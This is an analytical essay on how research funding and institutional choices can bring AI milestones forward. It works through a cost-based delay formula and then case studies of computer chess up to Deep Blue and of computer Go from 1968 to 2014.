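# How Funding and Institutions Affect When AI Milestones Are Reached

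## How money and institutions can change the date of an AI result

AI research needs money for researchers' time, computing power and data. Governments, companies and universities have spent very different amounts at different times and organised the work in very different ways. It is hard to tell whether these differences changed when results came, because each result came only once.

Computer Go is a good example of the difficulty. Go is a board game with far too many possible positions for a program to search them all, and for decades programs played it badly. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals. Just before the match, Brundage pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people and far more hardware than any earlier Go program. He thought the same algorithms would probably have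 fallen short of superhuman play ten or twenty years earlier, for lack of hardware. He also reported that game-AI experts at a meeting about a year before had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone similar could speed up progress in Go. Both views can be right if money brought the result forward by a few years rather than twenty.

A milestone is a datable AI result with a stated test, such as beating the champion at Go. The counterfactual delay is the time between when a result came and when it would have come if one input, such as funding, had been different. The length of the delay depends on the binding constraint, which is the input whose shortage holds a result back at a given time, so that more of the others would not help much. For instance, according to OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, most neural-network results between 2012 and 2014 used only one to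 eight graphics processors (GPUs) because few groups had the infrastructure to train on many at once. A bigger budget for chips would have changed few dates in those years, though spending the same money on engineers might have changed some.

### What money buys

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as three inputs to progress at the frontier. Compute is the amount of calculation used to build a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It includes training compute, which produces the final model, and experimental compute, which is used to test ideas beforehand. A group with money can get compute quickly if chips are for sale, and it can pay people to collect or label data.

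Money can also buy researchers' time, but only from people who are already trained. New researchers take years to train, so a laboratory that doubles its salaries mostly moves people from one employer to another. This matters a good deal if AI output depends more on researchers than on compute. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) models AI output as proportional to compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8. With those exponents, doubling compute alone raises output by about 15%, while doubling researchers alone raises it by about 74%. The model fits papers and patents fairly well over several decades, but benchmark scores have grown faster than it predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk inferred the exponents from the share of value added that American research organisations spend on pay, rather than observing them directly.

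AI funders have little control over how fast chips get cheaper. Douglas and Verstyuk found that the enormous growth in the American stock of computing power came almost entirely from falling prices, while investment grew much more modestly. For most of AI's history, demand from computer users in general drove those prices down.

Of the things money can buy, new ideas are the least predictable. OpenAI listed several that needed very little compute, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations a second). An automated search for network designs from the same period took 22 to 31, roughly 250 to 350 times as much. These figures leave out failed experiments, so they understate the compute used to find the transformer. Even so, compute is very unlikely to have been the main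 obstacle to an idea that needed so little of it.

### What an institution decides

Two organisations with the same budget can still reach a result years apart, because each decides which problems to put people on. Facebook had plenty of money, but by Brundage's account it had only one or two people working on Go in the months before AlphaGo's victory. DeepMind had more than a dozen. A university department with equal funds could not easily have assigned that many, since its members choose their own problems and its students need separate theses.

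The length of support matters because calculation gets cheaper over time. If its price halves every 2.5 years, it falls by a little more than half during a three-year project and sixteenfold over ten years. A laboratory with ten years of secure funding can therefore start on something that is not yet affordable. Institutions also decide whether outsiders may read the results, use the code or download the data. These decisions strongly affect the date of the second success, though not the first.

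### The delay from cost alone

The simplest model of a delay ignores all of this and looks only at the price of calculation. Suppose that a known method will produce the result and that the cost of carrying it out halves every h years. A rich group can afford it today. A poor group has 1/K of the money, so it has to wait until the cost has fallen by a factor of K. After t years the cost has fallen by 2^(t/h), and setting that equal to K gives:

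delay = h × log₂(K)

If K = 100, log₂(K) is about 6.6. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives a measured value for h of about 2.5 years. That is how long price-performance, the amount of calculation a dollar of hardware buys, took to double across 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. The poor group is then about 6.6 × 2.5, or 17, years late.

That is too pessimistic, because methods also improve. This algorithmic progress lets a group reach the same result with less compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured it for image recognition by calculating how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy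 after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. Counting only those 62 passes reduces the gain to 30-fold, but lengthens the halving time by only a month or two.

Gains in hardware and algorithms multiply, so their halving rates add. Hardware contributes 1/2.5 = 0.4 halvings a year and algorithms 1/1.33 = 0.75, for a total of 1.15, or one halving every 0.87 years. The delay for K = 100 drops to about 6 years. It would differ for other tasks. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold algorithmic gain in three years, and at that rate, with the same hardware gains, the poor group would be less than three years behind.

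By the same formula, getting a result t years earlier multiplies its cost by 2^(t/h). At h = 0.87, that is about 54 times the money for five years and about 2,900 times for ten. If Go followed a trend similar to image recognition's, a generous funder might have brought the result forward by a few years, but bringing it forward by a decade would have cost thousands of times more.

Current estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher and much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Hardware progress has also sped up. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* puts the doubling time at 1.7 years for AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025. Putting these figures into the formula gives the last three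 rows below.

| Algorithmic progress | Hardware price halves every | Combined halving time | Delay for K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 17 years |
| Halving every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 2.5 years | 0.87 years | 6 years |
| 2× a year (low end, Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 0.63 years | 4 years |
| 10× a year (best guess, Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 0.26 years | 1.7 years |
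| 50× a year (high end, Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 0.16 years | 1.1 years |

Published estimates of the yearly gain from better training recipes range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, an even wider spread than Ho's interval. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), one of the more careful attempts, illustrates why. It puts 179 models on a single scale of capability, estimates how much capability extra compute adds when the training recipe stays the same, and attributes the rest of the improvement to better recipes. The estimate of compute's effect rests on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. Two of the families implied a gain of four- or fivefold a year from better recipes, and the third implied twentyfold. The paper's central estimate is sixfold, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. A hundredfold gap in funding therefore probably means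 a delay of one to four years today, and the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that somebody has already found the method. Hernandez and Brown guessed that a scaled-up version of DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari-playing program, could easily have needed a thousand times more compute, or even more than that, to reach AlphaGo's level. A poor group that starts after the better method is published avoids that extra compute, but no group would avoid it if the rich group had never taken up the problem. Hernandez and Brown also counted only the final training run, so we can't tell from the 16-month halving time whether the compute needed for experiments fell at the same pace.

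It also assumes that the poor group's budget stays constant. A growing budget adds a third rate to the sum, so if the money doubles every two years, the 6-year delay becomes 4. But poor groups may also pay more for the same calculation, which would lengthen the delay. Google and Amazon get their own chips at close to production cost, while most other buyers pay Nvidia's margin, so a hundredfold gap in dollars can be a wider gap in compute.

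The most doubtful assumption is that the poor group benefits from other people's improvements. Secrecy can prevent this, and so can the small scale of the group's models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from small models to measure how much each contributed. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature still left the total below a hundredfold. They think this is because the largest gains grow with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the older design it displaced, at an easy performance target, and 29 times less at a harder one. If hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, a group with a hundredth of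 the money is delayed by about 4 years if it gets the whole 22,000-fold gain, and by at least 6.5 years if it gets less than a hundredfold. The experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP and the extrapolation runs to 10^23, so the size of the effect at the frontier is a guess. Within the range they tested, the direction looks sound to me for small and large laboratories alike.

The formula also gives too short a delay when funding shrinks across the whole field, not just for one group, because h itself gets longer. Hernandez and Brown noted that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and thought this growth was probably important for sustaining algorithmic progress.

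### Four kinds of evidence

Nobody can rerun history with a different budget, so the evidence on counterfactual delay is indirect. The most concrete evidence is the replication lag, the time until a second, usually poorer group matches a result. Both events have dates, so the lag can be measured. But the second group knows the result is possible, and often knows how it was achieved. It may even learn directly from the first group's system. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capability for about 3% of its training compute, but could not have been distilled without the original. Replication lags therefore tend to understate the counterfactual delay, though they can overstate it when the second group has little reason to hurry.

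Looking for breaks in trend after funding changed tests more directly whether funding affects progress. If it does, progress should have slowed in the AI winters, when, on the usual account, funding for AI and interest in it collapsed. OpenAI extended its compute data back to 1959 and found that the winters had little effect on training compute. Douglas and Verstyuk likewise found that 1974–1980 and 1987–2000 do not stand out in their series. I would not put much weight on either finding.

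OpenAI's older figures are accurate only to within a factor of ten, and they cover well-known results, so they leave out projects that never started for lack of money. Douglas and Verstyuk had one data point per decade before 2000, so their data can miss a slump from 1974 to 1980. Funders also often cut a field because it has stopped producing results, so slow progress can cause funding cuts as well as result from them.

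Old ideas that went unused are a different kind of evidence. If researchers published a method twenty years before anyone made it work, a lack of ideas probably wasn't what delayed the result. The obstacle may have been a lack of money, but it may equally have been a missing dataset or, as Brundage suspected for Go, chips that no budget could buy. Hindsight makes this evidence, too, look stronger than it is, because people remember the neglected ideas that later succeeded. A funder at the time would have had to pick those out from all the ideas that never did.

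Participants' testimony can fill some of these gaps, because the people who did the work know what they were short of. But they also have interests that can bias their accounts. Researchers who live on grants have reason to blame a lack of money, and Hernandez and Brown warn that researchers have an incentive to stress the novelty of their own methods. Participants' forecasts also disagree. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, expected the victory over top professionals to take another decade or so. Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage about a year before AlphaGo's match that it would take five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend of existing programs, nearly all of them the work of small teams, and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by one year. Taken alone, his forecast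 would mean that DeepMind's money made almost no difference to the date. But progress slowed after he made it, and Brundage guessed that AlphaGo had come perhaps a few years early.

---

*Correction to two sentences above. In the paragraph on Gundlach and colleagues, the last sentence should read: "The direction of the effect is better supported, since it appears within the range that they tested." In the paragraph on breaks in trend, "I would not put much weight on either finding" should read: "Neither finding deserves much weight."*

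## Computer chess: from student projects to IBM's Deep Blue

Chess is a good case for estimating a counterfactual delay because programs on much cheaper computers matched IBM's Deep Blue within ten years. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. IBM had spent eight years and millions of dollars on the project, but the design grew out of work that a graduate student began in 1985 with very little money.

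### Who paid for chess programs

Many early chess programs ran on computers that laboratories had bought for other work. When the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify spending expensive computer time on chess in 1965, he called it the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) argues that researchers chose chess partly because it was convenient for them and their institutions. Players had already recorded a huge number of games in a notation that was easy to convert for computers. Rating systems such as Elo, which calculates a player's strength from results against rated opponents, let researchers measure a program's progress from year to year. That was valuable in the 1970s, when AI funding fell and researchers working on language or reasoning had no such measure. Ensmenger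 explains why chess was attractive but doesn't show how much extra money it drew, because he gives no budgets for chess or competing research areas.

Belle, the leading chess machine of the early 1980s, was a side project at Bell Labs. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, built it with Joe Condon, using custom circuits that searched about 160,000 positions a second. According to Bell Labs' *Ken, Unix, and Games*, the machine they built to wire Belle's circuits also wired other research hardware there, so part of the spending benefited other projects.

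The Fredkin Prize, set up in 1980, rewarded progress towards a computer world champion. The Chessprogramming wiki lists awards of $5,000 for the first machine to reach master level, $10,000 for international master level and $100,000 for beating the world champion. Belle won the first award, the students who built Deep Thought at Carnegie Mellon University won the second in 1989, and three members of IBM's team shared the third in 1997. The prize gave everyone a clear target, but the money came after the work and would have paid for little of it.

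Deep Thought grew out of a disagreement at Carnegie Mellon. A team there under Hans Berliner had spent several years on a machine called Hitech, which used one chip for each of the board's 64 squares, plus some extras. Feng-hsiung Hsu, then a graduate student in chip design, thought one chip could do the job. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), he explains that Belle used thousands of transistors to store a record of the moves it had already searched. His chip recomputed that information each time, with about 20 transistors per square. He gave himself six months to design it, and his supervisor, H. T. Kung, let him drop his planned thesis topic. In theory the chip could search two million positions a second, more than ten times Belle's speed.

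Kung later gave the students about $5,000 to build Deep Thought, not counting their stipends or the chips, which came from an earlier batch. In May 1988 Deep Thought played at a level of 2,551 in a tournament against human masters, the highest any computer had reached. It surpassed Hitech despite starting several years later, so the limiting factor at this stage was probably a good chip design, which a student free to change his thesis could produce for little money.

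### What IBM added

IBM hired the team in 1989, and Kasparov beat Deep Thought 2–0 that year. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu writes that full-scale work on a new chip began in 1992, and that the first version was finished in 1995 and a revised one in 1997. IBM's support was not guaranteed. A Slashdot review of Hsu's book says the team had to win or draw an exhibition match for the project to survive. They got the program working with four hours to spare and drew the match.

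Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½. For the rematch, the machine used 480 of the new chips and searched about 200 million positions a second, some 1,250 times as many as Belle. Hsu (1999) recalled in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that his goal for Deep Thought was to see what a Belle-class machine would do if it ran a thousand times faster, which is close to the speedup Deep Blue reached.

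Deep Blue's total cost is uncertain. Business Standard reported in May 1997 that IBM spent about $5 million staging the match. Chess Daily News (2007) gave the same sum as the cost of the whole feat, but it may have been loosely repeating the match figure. If five people cost IBM $200,000 a year each for eight years, their pay alone would come to $8 million. A total above $10 million therefore seems likely, but the salary figure is a guess.

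### Why faster hardware meant stronger play

A chess program uses a procedure called minimax. It looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and scores each final position with an evaluation function that counts the pieces and adds points for things like control of important squares. It then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move.

A chess program can start with a crude evaluation function, because searching ahead makes up for some of what the function lacks. A program that scores positions only by the value of the pieces will still favor trapping a bishop if it searches far enough to reach the capture. Nobody had an equally workable evaluation function for Go, where a much smaller effort made slow progress.

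A typical chess position has about 38 legal moves, so searching one ply (a move by one side) further ahead would multiply the work by 38. Alpha–beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move, and at best it cuts this factor to about the square root of 38, or roughly 6.

An experiment with Belle put a value on each ply. Versions of the program that searched to different depths played one another, and each extra ply added about 200 rating points. If a ply takes six times the calculation, the gain from faster hardware is:

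rating gain = 200 × log₆(speed-up)

That comes to about 77 points for every doubling of speed. Each doubling adds a similar number of points, which is a more accurate description than Ensmenger's, that chess performance rises linearly with computing power. Because hardware speed kept doubling, ratings could climb steadily.

Hsu used this curve to estimate how well a faster Belle might play. Belle played at about the level of an American national master, roughly 800 points below the world champion. By the formula, gaining 800 points would require searching four plies deeper, which takes about 1,300 times the speed. Hsu and his fellow students noticed that a thousandfold speed-up might be enough on paper, but they doubted it would be in practice.

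Their doubt was justified, because the gain per ply shrinks as programs search deeper. The archived encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)* cites an estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn of only 50 to 70 points per ply. Kasparov's rating in 1997 was 2,820, about 270 points above Deep Thought's 1988 result. Closing that gap would have taken a machine 11 times as fast at 200 points a ply, but about 3,200 times as fast at 60 points.

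| Machine | Positions searched per second | Approximate playing strength |
|---|---|---|
| Belle, early 1980s | 160,000 | 2,200 (master level) |
| ChipTest, Deep Thought's forerunner, 1987–88 | 300,000–400,000 | just over 2,500 in one tournament |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | 2,880 from six games |

The last rating is calculated from Deep Blue's score of 58% against a player rated 2,820. From ChipTest to Deep Blue, speed rose 500- to 700-fold, enough to search about three and a half plies deeper, and strength rose by about 380 points. That is a little over 100 points per ply, though some of the gain may have come from better chess knowledge. These numbers are rough because six games leave a standard error of about 100 points, and American and international ratings use slightly different scales.

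By 1996 speed was no longer the main problem. Before the rematch, C. J. Tan, who led IBM's team, said in Discover's *Deeper Blue?* that he would not bother to make the machine faster. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster, played against it daily to find its weaknesses, and the team used what he found to change the evaluation function, which ended up with about 3,000 terms.

This work mattered in the last game of the rematch, when Kasparov let Deep Blue sacrifice a knight for a pawn to attack his king. Commercial programs of the time lost from the attacking side of this position because they stopped to win back material and let the attack fade. Deep Blue put a higher value on the exposed king and kept attacking. Hsu said in his Computer History Museum interview that he thought even the 1996 version would have lost from there. At this stage, IBM's money could still help by paying for a grandmaster's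 time and a redesigned chip, rather than for more chips of the old kind.

### How far IBM brought the date forward

The simplest estimate compares 1997 with the dates when commercial programs on PC-class computers drew with or beat players of the same standard.

| Match | Result | Years after Deep Blue's win |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Kramnik against Deep Fritz, October 2002 | 4–4 | 5.4 |
| Kasparov against Deep Junior, early 2003 | 3–3 | 5.7 |
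| Kasparov against X3D Fritz, November 2003 | 2–2 | 6.5 |
| Kramnik against Deep Fritz, late 2006 | 4–2 to Deep Fritz | 9.6 |

If only a win counts, the lag is nine and a half years. If a draw is enough, it is between five and six.

The draws are probably the fairer comparison, because Deep Blue's win was narrow. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* notes that Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that may have been a draw. If he had drawn it and the other games had gone the same way, the match would have ended 3–3. A software bug may also have unsettled him earlier.

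Match conditions also suggest that the later programs might have passed Deep Blue's test a year or two sooner than the table shows. IBM prepared Deep Blue in secret, so Kasparov had little to study, while Kramnik could practise against Deep Fritz before both of his matches. In this respect, the later programs faced a harder test. Kramnik's 2006 defeat is also a poor marker of when computers drew level with the best human players, since he lost one game by overlooking a checkmate in one move. Deep Blue's results can't settle the date either, because the 1997 version played only six public games, all against Kasparov, before IBM retired it.

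The PC programs caught up with Deep Blue partly by searching more selectively. They searched only a few million positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million, but Hsu pointed out that commercial programs pruned heavily, which Deep Blue did not, so less of their search went to poor moves. If Deep Blue cost about a hundred times as much as the computers that later matched it, a lag of 5.4 to 9.6 years means the cost of this level of play halved every 0.8 to 1.4 years. The hundredfold ratio is only a guess, but the resulting range includes the 0.87-year halving time for image recognition.

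The replication lag only approximates how much later the result would have come without IBM. It could be an overestimate, because another company might have hired Hsu's group, or a university might have built a larger version of Deep Thought, and either could have beaten the champion before PCs were ready. Beating a champion also brought less glory after 1997, so PC programmers had less reason to arrange a match as soon as they could win it. But they could learn from Deep Blue's games, which may have shortened the lag. Overall, IBM probably brought the result forward by three to nine years, most likely five or six.

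### Engineering over understanding

Many AI researchers had hoped that a champion program would teach them something about thinking. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing, producing some science but mainly very fast fruit flies. Ensmenger agrees that computer chess produced little new theory, and blames tournaments for rewarding any method that won. After a minimax program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned programs that tried to pick out promising moves as people do.

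Hsu said his team started out caring only about speed. Newborn, who helped to organise the computer chess tournaments, defended them in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013), saying that they separated talk from action in a science with a lot of talk. Hsu's account of the early selective programs supports him to some extent. In that account, programmers found it very hard to write reliable rules for discarding moves, and the programs improved when David Slate and Larry Atkin dropped those rules and searched every move.

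McCarthy's complaint bears on when milestones were reached because the people and money devoted to chess might have produced other results sooner. Ensmenger suggests that AI research might have gone in a very different direction if researchers had taken up Go instead. But minimax works poorly for Go, so Go programs would have improved much less each year, and yearly improvement was a large part of why chess was easy to support.

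## Computer Go from 1968 to 2014: small teams and slow progress

Go had much less support than chess, but it was also much harder for the programming methods of the time. Players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than their opponent. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) reports that some Go positions have over 250 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess. Even with the best possible pruning, searching one ply (one player's move) deeper multiplies the work by about 16 (the square root of 250) in Go and 6 in chess. A thousandfold speed-up therefore lets a chess program search almost four plies deeper, but a Go program only two and a half.

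Scoring a position is an even bigger problem. A chess program can judge a position fairly well by counting pieces. In Go all stones are alike, and their value depends on which groups will survive, which may not become clear for many moves. This makes Go hard for programs even on the small 9-by-9 board that beginners use. That board has about 10^38 possible positions, fewer than the 10^45 in chess, yet no program beat a world-class player on it without a handicap until 2009, twelve years after Deep Blue's win.

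### Who worked on Go

In 1968 Albert Zobrist wrote the first program to play a complete game of Go, as part of a doctoral thesis on pattern recognition. In the 1970s Walter Reitman, a psychologist, and Bruce Wilcox, a programmer, built another at the University of Michigan, mainly to study how people solve problems. Wilcox later wrote a commercial program, Nemesis.

Most of the strong programs that followed each had a single programmer. The physicist Bernd Brügmann recalled in *Monte Carlo Go* (1993) that in 1986 David Fotland wished he had other programs to compete with, because he found it hard to tell how good his own was. Fotland's website, Smart Games, lists 39 leading or regular entrants in the main tournaments between 1987 and 2001, 38 of them each under one programmer's name, though some of these people may have had helpers. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) still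 found that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs. There are no good figures for what this work cost.

Programmers who sold their programs also had reason to keep the code private. In 1998 the programs that finished first and second in a Tokyo tournament turned out to be copies of Handtalk, the leading program of the time, and the organisers disqualified both.

GOG, written by the only team on the Smart Games list, came fourth in a 1992 tournament, behind Go Intellect, Handtalk and Goliath, each listed under one name. GOG was almost certainly Go Generation, from the institute that ran Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. The institute had government money and parallel computers that a lone programmer could not afford, although no separate budget for its Go work seems to be public. The result gives no sign that these resources produced a better program, but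 a single tournament is weak evidence.

In 1995, the Australian researchers Jay Burmeister and Janet Wiles wrote that Go had never received the kind of commitment that chess did in the 1960s and 1970s. But they also thought that Go programs lagged behind chess programs even after allowing for the smaller effort.

The way these programs worked helps explain the remaining gap. Programmers wrote down patterns and rules for judging groups of stones, and how well a program played depended largely on the quality of this knowledge, so a faster computer helped much less than in chess. Hiring more people to write rules might have helped more, but Brügmann thought the hardest part was combining different methods into one well-rounded player, and that work is difficult to divide among a large team.

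### The Ing Prize

Go did attract one very large prize. The Ing Foundation, a Taiwanese organisation that promoted the game, offered NT$40 million to the first program to beat a top professional in a best-of-seven match. That was about US$1.6 million by Smart Games' conversion, and over US$1 million at the 1998 exchange rate in computer-go.info's *Million-dollar prize on offer*. The offer expired in 2000.

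Each year the best program in the foundation's tournament could also play for smaller prizes against three youth champions, usually strong amateurs about 12 years old. The program started with a handicap of extra stones on the board, and the handicap fell each time a program won.

| Program's handicap | Prize (NT$) | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 17 stones | 100,000 | Goliath, 1991 |
| 15 stones | 150,000 | Handtalk, 1995 |
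| 13 stones | 200,000 | Handtalk, 1995 |
| 11 stones | 250,000 | Handtalk, 1997 |
| 9 stones | 400,000 | none |
| None, against a top professional | 40,000,000 | none |

In the final year the tournament winner, Wulu, lost all three of its nine-stone handicap games, according to computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*. Six years later the Taipei Times (2006) reported that no program had yet come close to beating a professional.

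The prize is a weak test of whether money would have helped because, like the Fredkin Prize in chess, it paid only after the work was done. The sums within reach were also small. All the handicap prizes that programs won between 1991 and 1997 came to NT$700,000, or about US$28,000, less than 2% of the top prize. The annual tournament also paid its winner about US$8,000. A programmer could not hire a team for several years with that money, and an investor in the 1990s had little reason to expect a share of the top prize.

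The handicap wins also made the programs look stronger than they were. *Computer Go Game Records* includes a 1997 exhibition in which Janice Kim, a professional of the lowest rank, gave Handtalk 25 stones and won. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an ordinary club player, gave 20 stones to a commercial version of one of the prize-winning programs and beat it. According to computer-go.info, he had spent many games learning its weaknesses. The programs' hand-written knowledge had gaps that a patient opponent could exploit repeatedly.

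### Random games instead of Go knowledge

Brügmann's 1993 article described a way to avoid needing most of this knowledge. The score is easy to count once a Go game is over, so his program, Gobble, played each position out to the end many times with largely random moves. It gave each move the average result of all the games that included it, and then tended to play the better moves earlier. It also swapped moves at random, less often as it went on, an idea Brügmann borrowed from simulated annealing, an optimisation method modelled on the slow cooling of metal.

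Amateur Go grades run from around 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upward. One grade is worth about one handicap stone. Gobble, which was programmed with little more than the rules, reached about 25 kyu on the 9-by-9 board. Gobble's simplest version needed three extra stones to have a chance against a free version of The Many Faces of Go, which Fotland, its author, rated at 16 kyu.

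This was a remarkable result for such a simple method, but it would not have persuaded someone with a 12-kyu program to start again. The idea attracted little attention for a decade. *Developments on Monte Carlo Go* (Enzenberger, 2004) presented a simpler version by Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter, who drew on work that Bruce Abramson had published in 1990. Abramson had proposed judging a position in any game by its expected result under random play. The basic idea was therefore available at least sixteen years before it became dominant in computer Go.

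### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Averages from random games have a serious weakness. A move can look good because most replies to it are bad, even if one reply refutes it. A program needs to find that reply and give it more weight.

*Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) showed how to do this. Earlier hybrids had run an ordinary minimax search and used random games only to score the positions at the end. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, used the results of the random games to decide where to grow the tree. As it ran more simulations, its estimate of a position's value shifted gradually from a plain average towards the minimax value.

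Monte Carlo tree search, as the method became known, repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position at the edge.
2. From there it plays a random game to the end.
3. It records the win or loss at every position along the path it took through the tree.
4. It adds a new position to the tree.

The first step requires a rule for choosing between moves. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a widely used one, called UCT, in 2006. The program picks the move with the highest value of:

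w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, w is the number of those that were won, and N is the total number of simulations from the position. The first term favours moves with a high win rate, and the second favours moves with few simulations. Programmers usually set the constant c by experiment, according to Wikipedia's *Monte Carlo tree search*.

Suppose c is 1.4 and a position has had 100 simulations. Move A has won 60 of 80, and move B has won 10 of 20. Move A scores 0.75 + 0.34 = 1.09, while move B scores 0.50 + 0.67 = 1.17. The program tries B next, despite its lower success rate, because 20 simulations are not enough to rule it out. If B keeps losing, its score soon falls below A's.

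When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest success rate. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, a move with 65,000 wins from 100,000 simulations is a safer choice than one with 7 wins from 10.

Many programs add a shortcut called RAVE, which gives credit to every point where the winning side placed a stone during a random game. RAVE resembles the averages that Brügmann used in 1993, so these programs combine part of his method with tree search.

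MoGo, a program from a French university group, adopted UCT and was among the strongest Go programs within about a year. By 2008 all the leading programs used Monte Carlo methods. In August 2009 Fuego, an open-source program from the University of Alberta, beat the professional Chou Chun-hsun on the 9-by-9 board without a handicap. By 2014 Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional on the full board with a four-stone handicap.

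### What faster computers added

With random games, Go programmers finally had a good use for faster hardware. Grace reports that each doubling of calculation added about 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. A program would therefore beat a copy of itself running at half the speed about 65% of the time. The Belle experiment implied a similar gain for chess, of 77 points per doubling.

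Better methods could substitute for a lot of hardware. In a 2008 test that Grace cites, MoGo with 64 simulations per move was about as strong as another program, FatMan, with 1,024. MoGo needed only a sixteenth as many simulations because it made better use of each one.

Grace estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, and that hardware accounted for around half of that. The hardware share is plausible. If computers double in speed every two years and each doubling adds 100 rating points, hardware adds 50 points a year, which is about half a stone, since a stone is worth roughly 100 points among amateurs.

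The estimate of one half is much less certain for the years before 2006. Both of the scaling tests behind it used Monte Carlo programs, and Grace found no readily available data on the hardware of the Ing Prize contenders. Those contenders probably gained less strength from faster hardware than Monte Carlo programs did, so their improvement would have come mostly from their programmers' work.

MoGo's matches on a Dutch supercomputer were the closest Go came to IBM's approach in chess. In August 2008, MoGo used 800 processors to beat Kim Myungwan, an 8-dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap. In February 2009, it beat Chou Chun-hsun with seven stones. But a month after the Kim match, Crazy Stone beat another professional, Kaori Aoba, with eight stones while running on an eight-core PC.

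If every doubling were worth a stone, a hundred times as many processors should have given MoGo an advantage of six or seven stones. The matches show no advantage that large, though they are not a clean comparison because Aoba held a lower grade than Kim and the time limits differed. Still, the scaling tests would predict a large shortfall. The gains shrank as the number of simulations rose, and in tests of another program, Pachi, they shrank further on clusters whose machines did not share memory. A sponsor could buy a supercomputer for Go in 2008, but it would have added much less strength than the same increase in speed on one machine.

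### Could it have happened in 1993?

An idea from 1993 transformed the field in 2006. Better support probably could not have brought this about thirteen years earlier, because the computers of 1993 were not powerful enough.

Brügmann's figures show that computers were too slow to value moves accurately within tournament time limits. The error in a move's average value falls only with the square root of the number of games. If the scores of random games vary by about 100 points, a program needs around 10,000 games to value a move to within one point. His PC took about a minute to play several hundred games on the 9-by-9 board, so 10,000 would have taken about 20 minutes. A workstation would have needed one or two minutes, and perhaps four to eight on the full board, where games last about four and a half times as long. Under the Ing Prize rules, a program had an hour for all its moves before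 it began to lose points.

Tree search was also impractical for Brügmann. He saw that a program could store separate averages for moves that followed particular earlier moves, and that extending this far enough would amount to a full tree search. But each extra distinction requires more games, and he could run only a few hundred per move, so he put the idea off.

The scaling figures give a rough estimate of how well the finished method could have played on his hardware. In 2009 the best programs played at about 1 dan on ordinary machines. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months to two years, those of 1993 were 8 to 11 doublings slower. At one stone per doubling, a 2009 program would have played at 8 to 11 kyu in 1993, only slightly better than the 12 kyu that The Many Faces of Go had earned against people on the Internet. A laboratory with ten workstations might have gained another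 three stones, because random games are easy to divide among machines. Its program would easily have been the best in the world, but still far too weak to challenge a professional.

Grace's figures also give an upper limit for the delay. Suppose Monte Carlo tree search had arrived in 1993 instead of 2006, and all later software improvements had also come thirteen years sooner. Software contributed half a stone a year, so programs would have been six or seven stones stronger at any given date. Since programs improved by a stone a year in total, they would have reached each level six or seven years earlier.

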